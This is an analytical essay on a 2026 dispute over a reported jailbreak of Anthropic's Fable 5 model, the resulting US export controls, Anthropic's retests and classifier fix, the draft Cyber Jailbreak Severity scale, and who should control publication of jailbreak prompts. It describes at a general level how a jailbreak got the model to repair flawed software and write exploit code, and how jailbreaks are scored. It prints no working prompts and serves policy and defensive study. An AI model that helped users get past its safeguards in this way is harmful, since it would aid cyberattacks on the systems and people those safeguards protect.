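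Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a much more alarming claim from administration officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos. If that were true, anyone who knew the workaround could have used Fable to get those abilities, and an emergency shutdown would have been easy to justify. No public evidence supports the claim, and everyone who has described Amazon's report in any detail describes something much weaker.

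In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said no other departments had formally reviewed the order, and none had to. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The government does not appear to have published any evaluation CAISI made before the order.

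### The report's one outside reader

Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seems to be the only outside expert to have read the report. According to her, the researchers took software with flaws that were already known or that they had planted, got Fable to help repair it, and then took several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work and thought trying to block it would make the model worse at defence.

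Moussouris had seen export controls go wrong before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of military and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The broad wording also covered people who reported flaws or responded to attacks, and she spent several years helping to negotiate exemptions for them.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, and the number later passed 80. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders, and that several other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same work. Stamos thought the White House was alarmed by Fable's ability to produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration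 that someone can exploit a flaw. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help.

Many of the signatories use other models at work, so their view of what those models can do deserves weight. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter should not be counted as dozens of independent checks of the report.

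Nobody who described the evidence was disinterested:

| Who | What they had seen | What they concluded | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its own research | Fable could give information useful in a cyberattack | Has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers |
| Anthropic | Amazon's report and a demonstration | A minor jailbreak | Developed the model and was preparing to sell shares to the public |
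| US officials | Amazon's findings | A threat to national security | Responsible for preventing attacks, but already in dispute with Anthropic |
| Moussouris | Amazon's report, from Anthropic | Ordinary defensive work | Runs a security company; Anthropic chose her as a reader |

Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's business suffered, which makes its warning more believable, although it also had its own computers and customers to protect. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. But Anthropic could have picked someone it expected to agree with it, and a reader chosen by both sides would have been more persuasive. Choosing her also caused political trouble, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat",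 a source told Axios.

### What Anthropic's retests found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that other public models could find, without a jailbreak, the flaws Anthropic had seen in a demonstration. On 30 June Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest.

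These results are strong evidence that the work described in the report gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. The flaws were simple, and a task every model can do doesn't measure how much better the strongest one is. An attacker might have tried the same technique on harder, unfamiliar software, where Fable's extra ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described any tests on harder targets.

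Anthropic counts the jailbreak as a minor one that reached only into the safety margin. This is compatible with Moussouris's view that the work was legitimate. It was a jailbreak because the safeguards should have blocked the work, even though defenders do such work every day.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a few of the remaining cases the model may still give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking this technique, but seems to have been right that doing so would make the model less useful to defenders.

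The fix may also have prevented very little harm, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. The fix should do more good if the technique would also have worked on harder software, because attackers would then lose Fable's extra ability.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as an emergency. The two judgments don't quite contradict each other, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But the quotation comes from Anthropic, at a time when both sides wanted to end the dispute, so it is weaker evidence than CAISI's results.

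### The terms of Fable's return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington for talks over the weekend after the order. The talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department what technical analysis it had done before acting and how it distinguished Fable from other models.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The more dangerous version came back first, which made sense because Anthropic could control who used it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

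Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. It lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The exact terms are not public. Anthropic's own announcement goes further, promising to:

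- let government testers examine its most capable models, and their safeguards, before broad release;
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing;
- give officials its reports on misuse before publishing them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks.

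The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow that system, a threat that makes it less voluntary in practice.

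The episode could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might be less open with the government in future. A company that tests a partner's model may hesitate to tell officials about a weakness if that could lead to a worldwide shutdown, while a competitor might be eager to report it for the same reason.

### What secrecy protected

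Withholding the report hid the evidence more than it protected the technique. Anthropic's statement of 12 June described the general kind of request involved, and Moussouris published more detail three days later. These disclosures probably did little harm, because Fable was already offline and other models could do the same work. But outsiders still lacked the researchers' full results, including the exact software they had used, Fable's answers and the number of failed attempts. Without these, outsiders could not repeat the test properly, even on another model.

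They also could not tell how many discoveries there had been. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials, and Fox Business's sources said all six had found a workaround. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The six companies' warnings would be a strong reason for alarm if six teams had independently broken the safeguards within days, but would add almost nothing to a single warning if they all passed on the same report.

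The decision also caused disruption for people who had no say in it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. Security teams lost a tool that helped them find flaws before attackers did. None of these users could judge whether the danger justified the disruption.

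The government could have told them much more without helping attackers. A short public notice could have left out the prompts and still given the version tested, the number and seriousness of the flaws, whether weaker models could find them, and who had repeated the test.

### Would a quick confidential retest have been enough?

Both sides agreed that the technique worked but disagreed about how much it mattered. Part of that question was easy to test by comparing Fable with other public models, which Anthropic had done by the evening of the order. CAISI or the NSA could probably have repeated the comparison nearly as fast, since Amazon had the prompts and the other models were publicly available. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". That could mean the NSA repeated the test, or only that someone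 there read the report and found it convincing.

Finding out whether the technique could do something worse would have taken longer. Testers could have given the jailbroken Fable, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 the same difficult security tasks on unfamiliar software. If Fable had done no better than Opus, the jailbreak would have unlocked no special capability, but if it had done nearly as well as Mythos, officials would have been right to be alarmed. The tests would probably have given a useful first answer within a few days, and only the testers would have needed the prompts.

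Even a clear result might not have ended the dispute. Officials distrusted Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak, and there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should step in. A retest would have been most useful if both sides had accepted the tester and the standard beforehand. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models, judge the risk, and decide what could safely be made public.

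### The case for acting before certainty

Officials still had to decide what to do on the first day, before anyone could finish such tests. They had calls from other companies and a warning from a large Anthropic investor, which had reason to want the model to succeed. Anthropic had spent months saying that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave reassurances about Fable, but it also had the most to lose from a shutdown.

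Fable's safeguards were also weaker than the thousands of hours of testing before its release might suggest. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic did not consider any jailbreak found so far universal, but officials could reasonably have feared that a determined attacker was close to finding one that was. A cyberattack on a bank or power grid could do damage that a later fix would not undo.

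A simple calculation shows how even a doubtful report can justify a shutdown. Let *p* be the probability that the jailbreak is serious, *H* the expected harm from leaving the model online for a day if it is, and *C* the cost of a day's shutdown. Switching the model off for that day is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

If a day with a serious jailbreak would do 50 times as much harm as a day without the model, a shutdown is justified whenever *p* is above 2%. Suppose officials shut the model down when *p* is 10%. If a retest then lowers *p* to 1%, the shutdown is no longer justified. These figures are only illustrative, and *C* must include the attacks that defenders fail to prevent because they have lost the model.

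The best argument for acting early therefore supports a short suspension while someone runs the tests. But the order set no end date and required no tests. Officials could also have taken a less drastic step and asked Anthropic to send all of Fable's security work to Opus 4.8 until the results came in. Requests that Fable's classifiers blocked already went to Opus 4.8, so this might have been possible within a day or so, though probably not within 90 minutes. It would have inconvenienced security teams, and a jailbreak might still have disguised some security work as something else. But most people would have kept access to Fable while the testers found out whether Amazon's discovery was dangerous.

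## How severe must a jailbreak be before its details are withheld?

Few people would object to someone posting a trick that makes a chatbot swear, or defend posting one that helps attack power grids. For the cases in between, finders, developers and governments need a common way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026, soon after its dispute with the US government over how much Amazon's discovery mattered. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and is a sensible guide to how urgently a developer should act. But it can badly mislead someone deciding whether to publish, because publishing a jailbreak changes its grade.

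### How the scale works

Anthropic drafted the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing so that companies and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | Results as good as an expert's, or a big saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
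| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

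Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns the skill needed to get an AI model to cooperate once the attacker has the technique. A jailbreak that produced professional attack code after a week of expert prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Capability gain is lower if the model gives many answers and only a few work, because the attacker then needs an expert to pick out the working ones.

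The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is critical, while help with a database attack that appears in common tutorials is informational.

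If capability gain is zero, the grader stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Without this rule, the tutorial example could get a high total because the trick might be well known and work every time, even though an attacker who could learn the same thing from a tutorial gains nothing from the jailbreak. The rule doesn't help when the gain is tiny but not zero. Such a trick can still get full marks on the other axes and outrank a technique that gives expert help but is narrow and hard to use. Multiplying the scores would fix this but create a worse problem, because every well-kept secret would score zero for discoverability, and therefore zero overall, and look harmless.

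Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons to raise it:

- the model has produced something alarming in its own right, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable;
- the developer has no way to fix the weakness soon;
- the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another unfixed problem.

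The first reason applies to a narrow jailbreak that unlocks the one thing an attacker wants. The ban on lowering the level makes sense because a developer grading its own model will usually prefer a lower level. But the ban is only a partial protection, because the developer can still be lenient earlier, when it scores the four axes.

### Why the same jailbreak can become less severe

Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component, became public in December 2021. Anthropic built three hypothetical examples around it. In two of them, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can. In the third, someone does this today, when every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same work each time, but today's jailbreak is rated CJS-0, lower than the 2021 ones, because attackers no longer need the model's help.

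Anthropic uses a similar moving baseline to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It wants the classifiers to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but still let defenders look for flaws that those models can find.

A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison. The grade may soon be out of date. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, estimates in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. Someone who has kept a jailbreak secret for several months should grade it again before deciding what to do with it.

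But a jailbreak's grade may fall only because attackers can now get the same help elsewhere, which doesn't make people safer. A developer that releases a capable model with poor safeguards can lower the grades of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. That is reasonable for measuring how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but it would be a bad way to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

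### Publication changes the grade

A technique that took months to find and has been kept confidential scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score if the finder posts it online. Suppose finders had to withhold any technique graded high or above. A finder could publish a confidential technique because it was graded medium, and publishing it could raise the grade to high.

Two invented jailbreaks show why the finder has to compare the grades before and after publication. The first helps attackers break into a few old models of home router, and has circulated on public forums for months. The second is a universal jailbreak that works for almost any kind of cyberattack. A specialist team took three months to find it, and nobody else knows about it. For simplicity, every axis here runs from 0 to 4, and the invented cut-offs make totals of 1–4 low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16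 critical.

| | Router jailbreak, before | Router jailbreak, after | Universal jailbreak, before | Universal jailbreak, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Level | High | High | High | Critical |

Both jailbreaks start at the same level, so a rule based on current level would treat them alike. But publishing the universal jailbreak raises it to critical, while publishing the router jailbreak doesn't change its level, even though its starting total is higher.

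A prominent post could bring the router jailbreak to many new attackers, even though publication leaves its score unchanged. A technique gets the maximum score for discoverability whether it is in an obscure forum thread or on the front page of a newspaper. The finder can warn router owners without printing the prompts.

Finders should compare totals as well as levels. A jailbreak whose total rises from 13 to 16 on publication stays at the critical level, even though it has become much easier to get.

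The team can add up the scores the same way for more limited disclosures. If it described only the class of technique, discoverability might rise to 2, for a total of 12. If it published only after a complete fix, the technique would no longer work on that model, so capability gain would be zero and the grade would be CJS-0. The team would then need to score the jailbreak again on any competitor's model where it still worked.

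The CJS scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and handles this problem more neatly. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), graders score the qualities of a flaw that stay the same separately from the threat, which changes over time. For the basic score, they assume the worst about the threat. A jailbreak could similarly have two grades, one for the present and one that assumes everyone knows the technique, and the finder would look at the gap between them.

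Another scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, comes from a bug bounty programme for AI models and gives a score out of 10 that leaves out secrecy. The share of vendors affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, and the range of subjects and the danger of the answers for 30% each. A jailbreak that works on five vendors' models rather than one gets 2 extra points. This is a useful addition because Anthropic's breadth axis counts tasks, not companies. Leaving out secrecy avoids the confusion, but the finder can't use the score to judge how much harm publication would add.

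Discoverability would also be easier to grade if it were measured in a unit such as dollars, which FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses for its cost estimates. Two graders are more likely to agree on a cost of $300 or $14,000 than on what counts as specialist work.

### From a grade to a decision

Even two accurate grades measure only the harm. The CJS scale has no measure of what defenders would learn from publication and no list of what to do at each level. Biologists and journals have tried to supply both.

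The Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the research organisation RAND, wanted a procedure for its own researchers. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out 26 questions about what a project might reveal, who could misuse it and whom it might help. The lead researcher answers the first ten with the proposal and the rest within eight weeks of starting, then reviews all the answers before publication. Some answers produce scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of misuse and for its consequences. The two scores place the project in a five-by-five grid with four possible outcomes:

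- **Low risk:** carry on as normal.
- **Intermediate risk:** do the research, but publish it without hazardous details such as the method.
- **High risk:** do the research, but share the results only with people who need them.
- **Critical risk:** don't do the research.

For example, a project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 is in the intermediate group. The framework's best feature is its intermediate options between publication and silence. The critical outcome comes too late for someone who already has a jailbreak, but it could still stop them from extending it to more models.

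Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid works badly for unlikely disasters. It puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same row, though for a disaster that would kill a million people, these mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend estimating the expected harm directly in such cases. Jailbreaks that help with biological weapons are one example, since most people who see one will never misuse it, but a single person who did could kill a great many people.

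Journals use a simpler test. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, requires the benefit of publishing dangerous information to outweigh the risk. The publisher may seek expert advice or send a manuscript to reviewers who assess only its potential for misuse. It expects to refuse an otherwise acceptable paper only very rarely. Because the policy has no scores, two editors could reach opposite decisions, but both must consider what readers would gain.

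By this test, the team with the invented universal jailbreak should wait for the fix before publishing its prompts, since defenders would gain little from earlier publication. Springer reserves the right to retract or remove a published paper, but thousands of people could already have copied the prompts by then.

People in software security have learned not to base decisions on a severity score alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that the US cybersecurity agency CISA used to base federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores, then replaced them with a decision method that considers the circumstances. The scores did not account for whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the vulnerable system. Jailbreak grades have a similar gap, since the same technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer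 service chatbot.

A workable rule for cyber jailbreaks would be to withhold the prompts if publishing them would clearly raise the jailbreak's total score and leave it rated high or critical, unless defenders urgently need the prompts and can't get them privately. The finder would then grade the jailbreak again after the fix. Under this rule, the finder could publish the prompts for the router jailbreak but would have to delay publishing those for the universal one.

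### What would a scale for biology need?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. For biology, they suggest drawing on BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether models refuse the right questions. Fifteen specialists with doctoral-level expertise wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse 249 of them no matter who asks, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and always answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including topics close to dangerous ones.

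A grader could use these groups to judge a jailbreak's severity. A jailbreak that got answers only to the 144 harmless questions would be minor, while one that got answers to the 249 most dangerous would be very serious. SecureBio already uses BioTIER to help decide what to publish. It says its principles for assessing models allow it to withhold material that belongs in the refusal set or that experts consider hazardous.

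BioTIER was designed to measure whether a model refuses, not to grade jailbreaks. A model that answers a dangerous question may answer it wrongly. SecureBio plans to add tests of jailbreaks and answer quality, and to extend the prompts to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics.

A biological scale would also have to treat fixes differently. A fix can bring a cyber jailbreak's grade down to zero on that model, but it does nothing about weapon instructions that have already spread. Atanda and colleagues note that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical books and journals, though the programme never led to an attack. The scale should therefore grade the technique and the answers it produces separately, and a fix should lower only the technique's grade. In Anthropic's draft, an unusually dangerous answer is only an optional reason to raise the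 level.

Capability gain would also need a different definition for biology. A cyber jailbreak scores highest if it helps experts, but one of the main fears in biology is that a model could enable someone with only basic training to make a weapon, and that should be enough for the top score. A technique also shouldn't lose points because it works for only one pathogen, since one may be all an attacker needs. It would make more sense to measure breadth by how many stages of making a weapon the model can help with.

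A score of zero would be harder to justify for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. A tester can run a scanner to check whether existing tools find a software flaw, but nobody should build a weapon to test whether a textbook gives enough instruction. Even if every fact is already online, a model can add a lot by gathering the facts and correcting a beginner's mistakes. Several specialists should have to agree before a jailbreak gets a zero.

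The spread of permissive open-weight models makes a jailbreak's severity harder to grade. In SecureBio's tests, even the most cautious of these models refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. If such models become as capable as today's leading ones, jailbreaking a closed model will add less to the danger, just as finding Log4Shell now adds nothing. But software owners have had years to patch Log4Shell, while people have no equivalent protection from most pathogens, so the answers would still be dangerous even if the jailbreak received a lower grade.

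Even publishing a jailbreak's severity grade may be hazardous. If a company announced that an unfixed biological jailbreak of a named model was critical, attackers would know which model to target. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help. For a hosted model, a sensible compromise is to tell governments and affected developers the grade immediately, and the public after the jailbreak is fixed.

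For biology, the threshold for withholding should be low. If a specialist thinks a model's answers could materially help someone make a weapon, nobody should publish them, even after the developer has fixed the jailbreak. The prompts can follow the same rule as cyber prompts if they no longer work on any capable model.

### Developers grading their own failures

Anthropic reviews the cyber jailbreaks that people report in its own model, so it would be judging how severe its own model's failures are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to understate severity, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. They also point out that each company uses its own criteria, often unpublished, so one company may barely notice a jailbreak that another would treat as an emergency. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has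 found that the developers listen but dispute how severe the problems it reports are.

A public scale makes this harder to do unnoticed but still leaves some room for it, because the developer chooses which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with. A generous choice could reduce the capability gain to zero, which ends the scoring. Discoverability creates another problem, because a finder who keeps the technique confidential gets a lower grade than one who posts it. A bounty based on CJS level would therefore pay the less responsible finder more. Anthropic doesn't currently pay for cyber reports, but any company that adopts the scale for a paid programme should set the reward as if the technique were public.

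Finders have the opposite bias, since a critical jailbreak is better for their reputation than a minor one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose criteria detailed enough for a specialist to check a grade, and they would let finders appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and the decision would count in published statistics. Publishing all four scores, not just the final level, would show outsiders whether the finder and developer disagreed about the danger or only about how secret the technique was.

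Resilient Cyber thinks it makes sense for Anthropic to start by drafting the scale with other developers. But it warns that a scale owned by the companies it grades will raise the same doubts about credibility as a software vendor's own scoring system, so it would rather an established industry body took over the work. It favours OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

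In late November, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft. According to Ferreira, the Frontier Model Forum's proposal of 10 November grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so its scale is more likely than Anthropic's to become a common standard, but it is still written by the companies whose models' jailbreaks it would grade. No developer appears to have announced that it uses either scale to decide what finders may publish.

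## Who should decide what is published?

Whoever finds a jailbreak usually decides whether to publish it, unless a contract or a government restricts them. A journal or conference, the developer, an independent clearinghouse or the government could decide instead, but each lacks something needed to make the decision well. Splitting the responsibility would probably be better. The developer is in the best position to repair the model, but an independent body should control when the details are published, though no such body exists yet for jailbreaks.

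| Who decides | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Access to the facts | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Knows the technique, but often can't judge the harm | Independent of the developer, but gains from attention | Immediate | Their own tests only | Almost none without a contract |
| Journal or conference | Good on methods, uneven on weapons | Fairly good | Months | Whatever the authors submit | Mostly reputation |
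| Developer | Best on repairs | Poor | Hours or days | Best, with usage records and old versions | To its owners and, in some places, regulators |
| Clearinghouse | Could bring in specialists | Good, if its funding is | Days, if well staffed | Depends on finders and developers | Depends on its rules |
| Government | Strong in a few agencies | Independent of the developer, but has political interests | From a day to years | Intelligence and its own tests | To courts and voters, though secrecy weakens both |

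### The unilateralist's curse

A finder who has signed no agreement can publish a jailbreak within minutes, without anyone's permission. This leads to too much publication even if every finder means well, because when any one of several people can take a step alone, the person most optimistic about it decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

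Suppose that ten people independently find the same jailbreak, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each thinks about it honestly, but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues show where such error rates could come from. In their model, each person's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the value is positive. With four such people, the chance that somebody publishes is about 50%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased and the average estimate would usually be about right, because the person with the highest estimate can publish alone.

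The 65% figure holds only if the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they had all read the same blog posts and always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 10%. For real finders, it is probably somewhere in between.

A finder can correct for the curse by requiring a larger estimated net benefit before publishing. In one version of the model, someone deciding alone should publish whenever their estimate is above zero, but one of two people should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and one of four for about 1. Few people could put a number like that on a jailbreak. However, if many researchers have found a jailbreak, attackers probably have too, so publishing it does less harm. The finder should first estimate the harm, taking into account what attackers probably already know, and then allow for the chance of being the most optimistic person in the group.

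A second opinion is more practical than a group vote. If each of the ten people who have the jailbreak publishes only when an independent adviser agrees, and the adviser also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a mistaken publication falls from 65% to about 10%. A majority vote among the ten would reduce it to about 1 in 7,000, but they don't know one another, and asking around for others who have the jailbreak would alert more people to its existence.

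### The veto problem

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Suppose publishing a fixed jailbreak would do more good than harm, but any of ten parties can veto it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is then 65%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and who had to stay because one giantess refused.

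If a jailbreak affects three companies and each can veto publication, the chance of a wrongful veto is 27%. That figure is optimistic because it covers only honest mistakes, and all three companies would rather the public heard nothing.

A mistaken veto is easier to correct than a mistaken publication, because withheld details can still be released later, but nobody can recall a prompt that thousands of people have copied. This is a good reason to let several parties block publication before the jailbreak is fixed. The reason is much weaker after that, and it fails if nobody ever has to reconsider the veto.

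People also worry that a rule against acting alone would silence whistleblowers. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who acted alone have done far more good than harm, and that loyalty, punishment and conformity already hold them back. It acknowledges that weapons technology needs particular caution, but argues that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of that danger.

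This objection is weaker for jailbreak prompts than for leaked documents. Ellsberg had to release the documents because their contents were the scandal. Someone who wants to expose a negligent developer has to show that it left a dangerous jailbreak unfixed. They can do that without publishing the prompts if a credible tester has confirmed the result. Someone who finds a jailbreak should therefore be slow to publish the prompts without anyone else's agreement, but shouldn't need permission to say that the jailbreak exists.

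### Conferences and journals

Editors and reviewers can give a second opinion, as Nature does when it sends worrying biology papers for a risk assessment. AI conferences mostly ask authors to assess themselves. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to discuss the possible harms of their work in 2020. It later switched to a checklist, and the 2025 version also asked how authors would prevent misuse of any high-risk data or models they released. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics specialists, but authors largely decide for themselves whether to publish their prompts.

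The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, has published six recommendations on responsible publication for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It treats openness as a range. Authors can wait until a defence is ready, release their work in stages, or announce a publication date in advance to give others time to prepare. They can also wait until some event changes the case for publishing, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. That last option needs care because it is close to an excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject, that somebody else will soon publish anyway.

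The most useful idea for jailbreak papers is a pool of experts whom authors and reviewers could consult under a confidentiality agreement. The Partnership on AI suggests including security specialists, ethicists, people from affected communities and science fiction writers. A conference that received a paper on jailbreaks that elicit information about weapons could consult a biologist for a few days without recruiting one as a regular reviewer.

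Conference rules can also conflict with each other. In one of the partnership's hypothetical cases, a team decides that publishing its data would be irresponsible, and a conference rejects the paper because its rules require authors to share all data. This could easily happen with jailbreaks. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has expected authors to share their code and data by default and to justify anything they withhold. A conference with such a policy should state that an unfixed jailbreak is a good enough reason to withhold material.

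None of these rules stops anyone from posting a preprint, a paper put online before reviewers have approved it. AI researchers do this routinely, and conference decisions take months, so a reviewer may object to a prompt long after attackers have copied it. Conferences could refuse papers whose authors had already posted working prompts for an unfixed model. That would matter to a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job, but not to someone who posts jailbreaks on X for fun.

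### The developer

The developer needs the details early to repair the model, but it may lose customers or face lawsuits if people hear about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it withdrew its support after a public backlash.

Outsiders have little influence over what developers do with reports. FAR.AI found that companies set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which means "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

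A developer that controls publication too tightly may lose control of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn about what happens when companies make excessive legal threats or break promises to finders, citing an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's software. The veto problem also contributes to the unilateralist's curse, because people who think a company will never agree to publication have less reason to ask.

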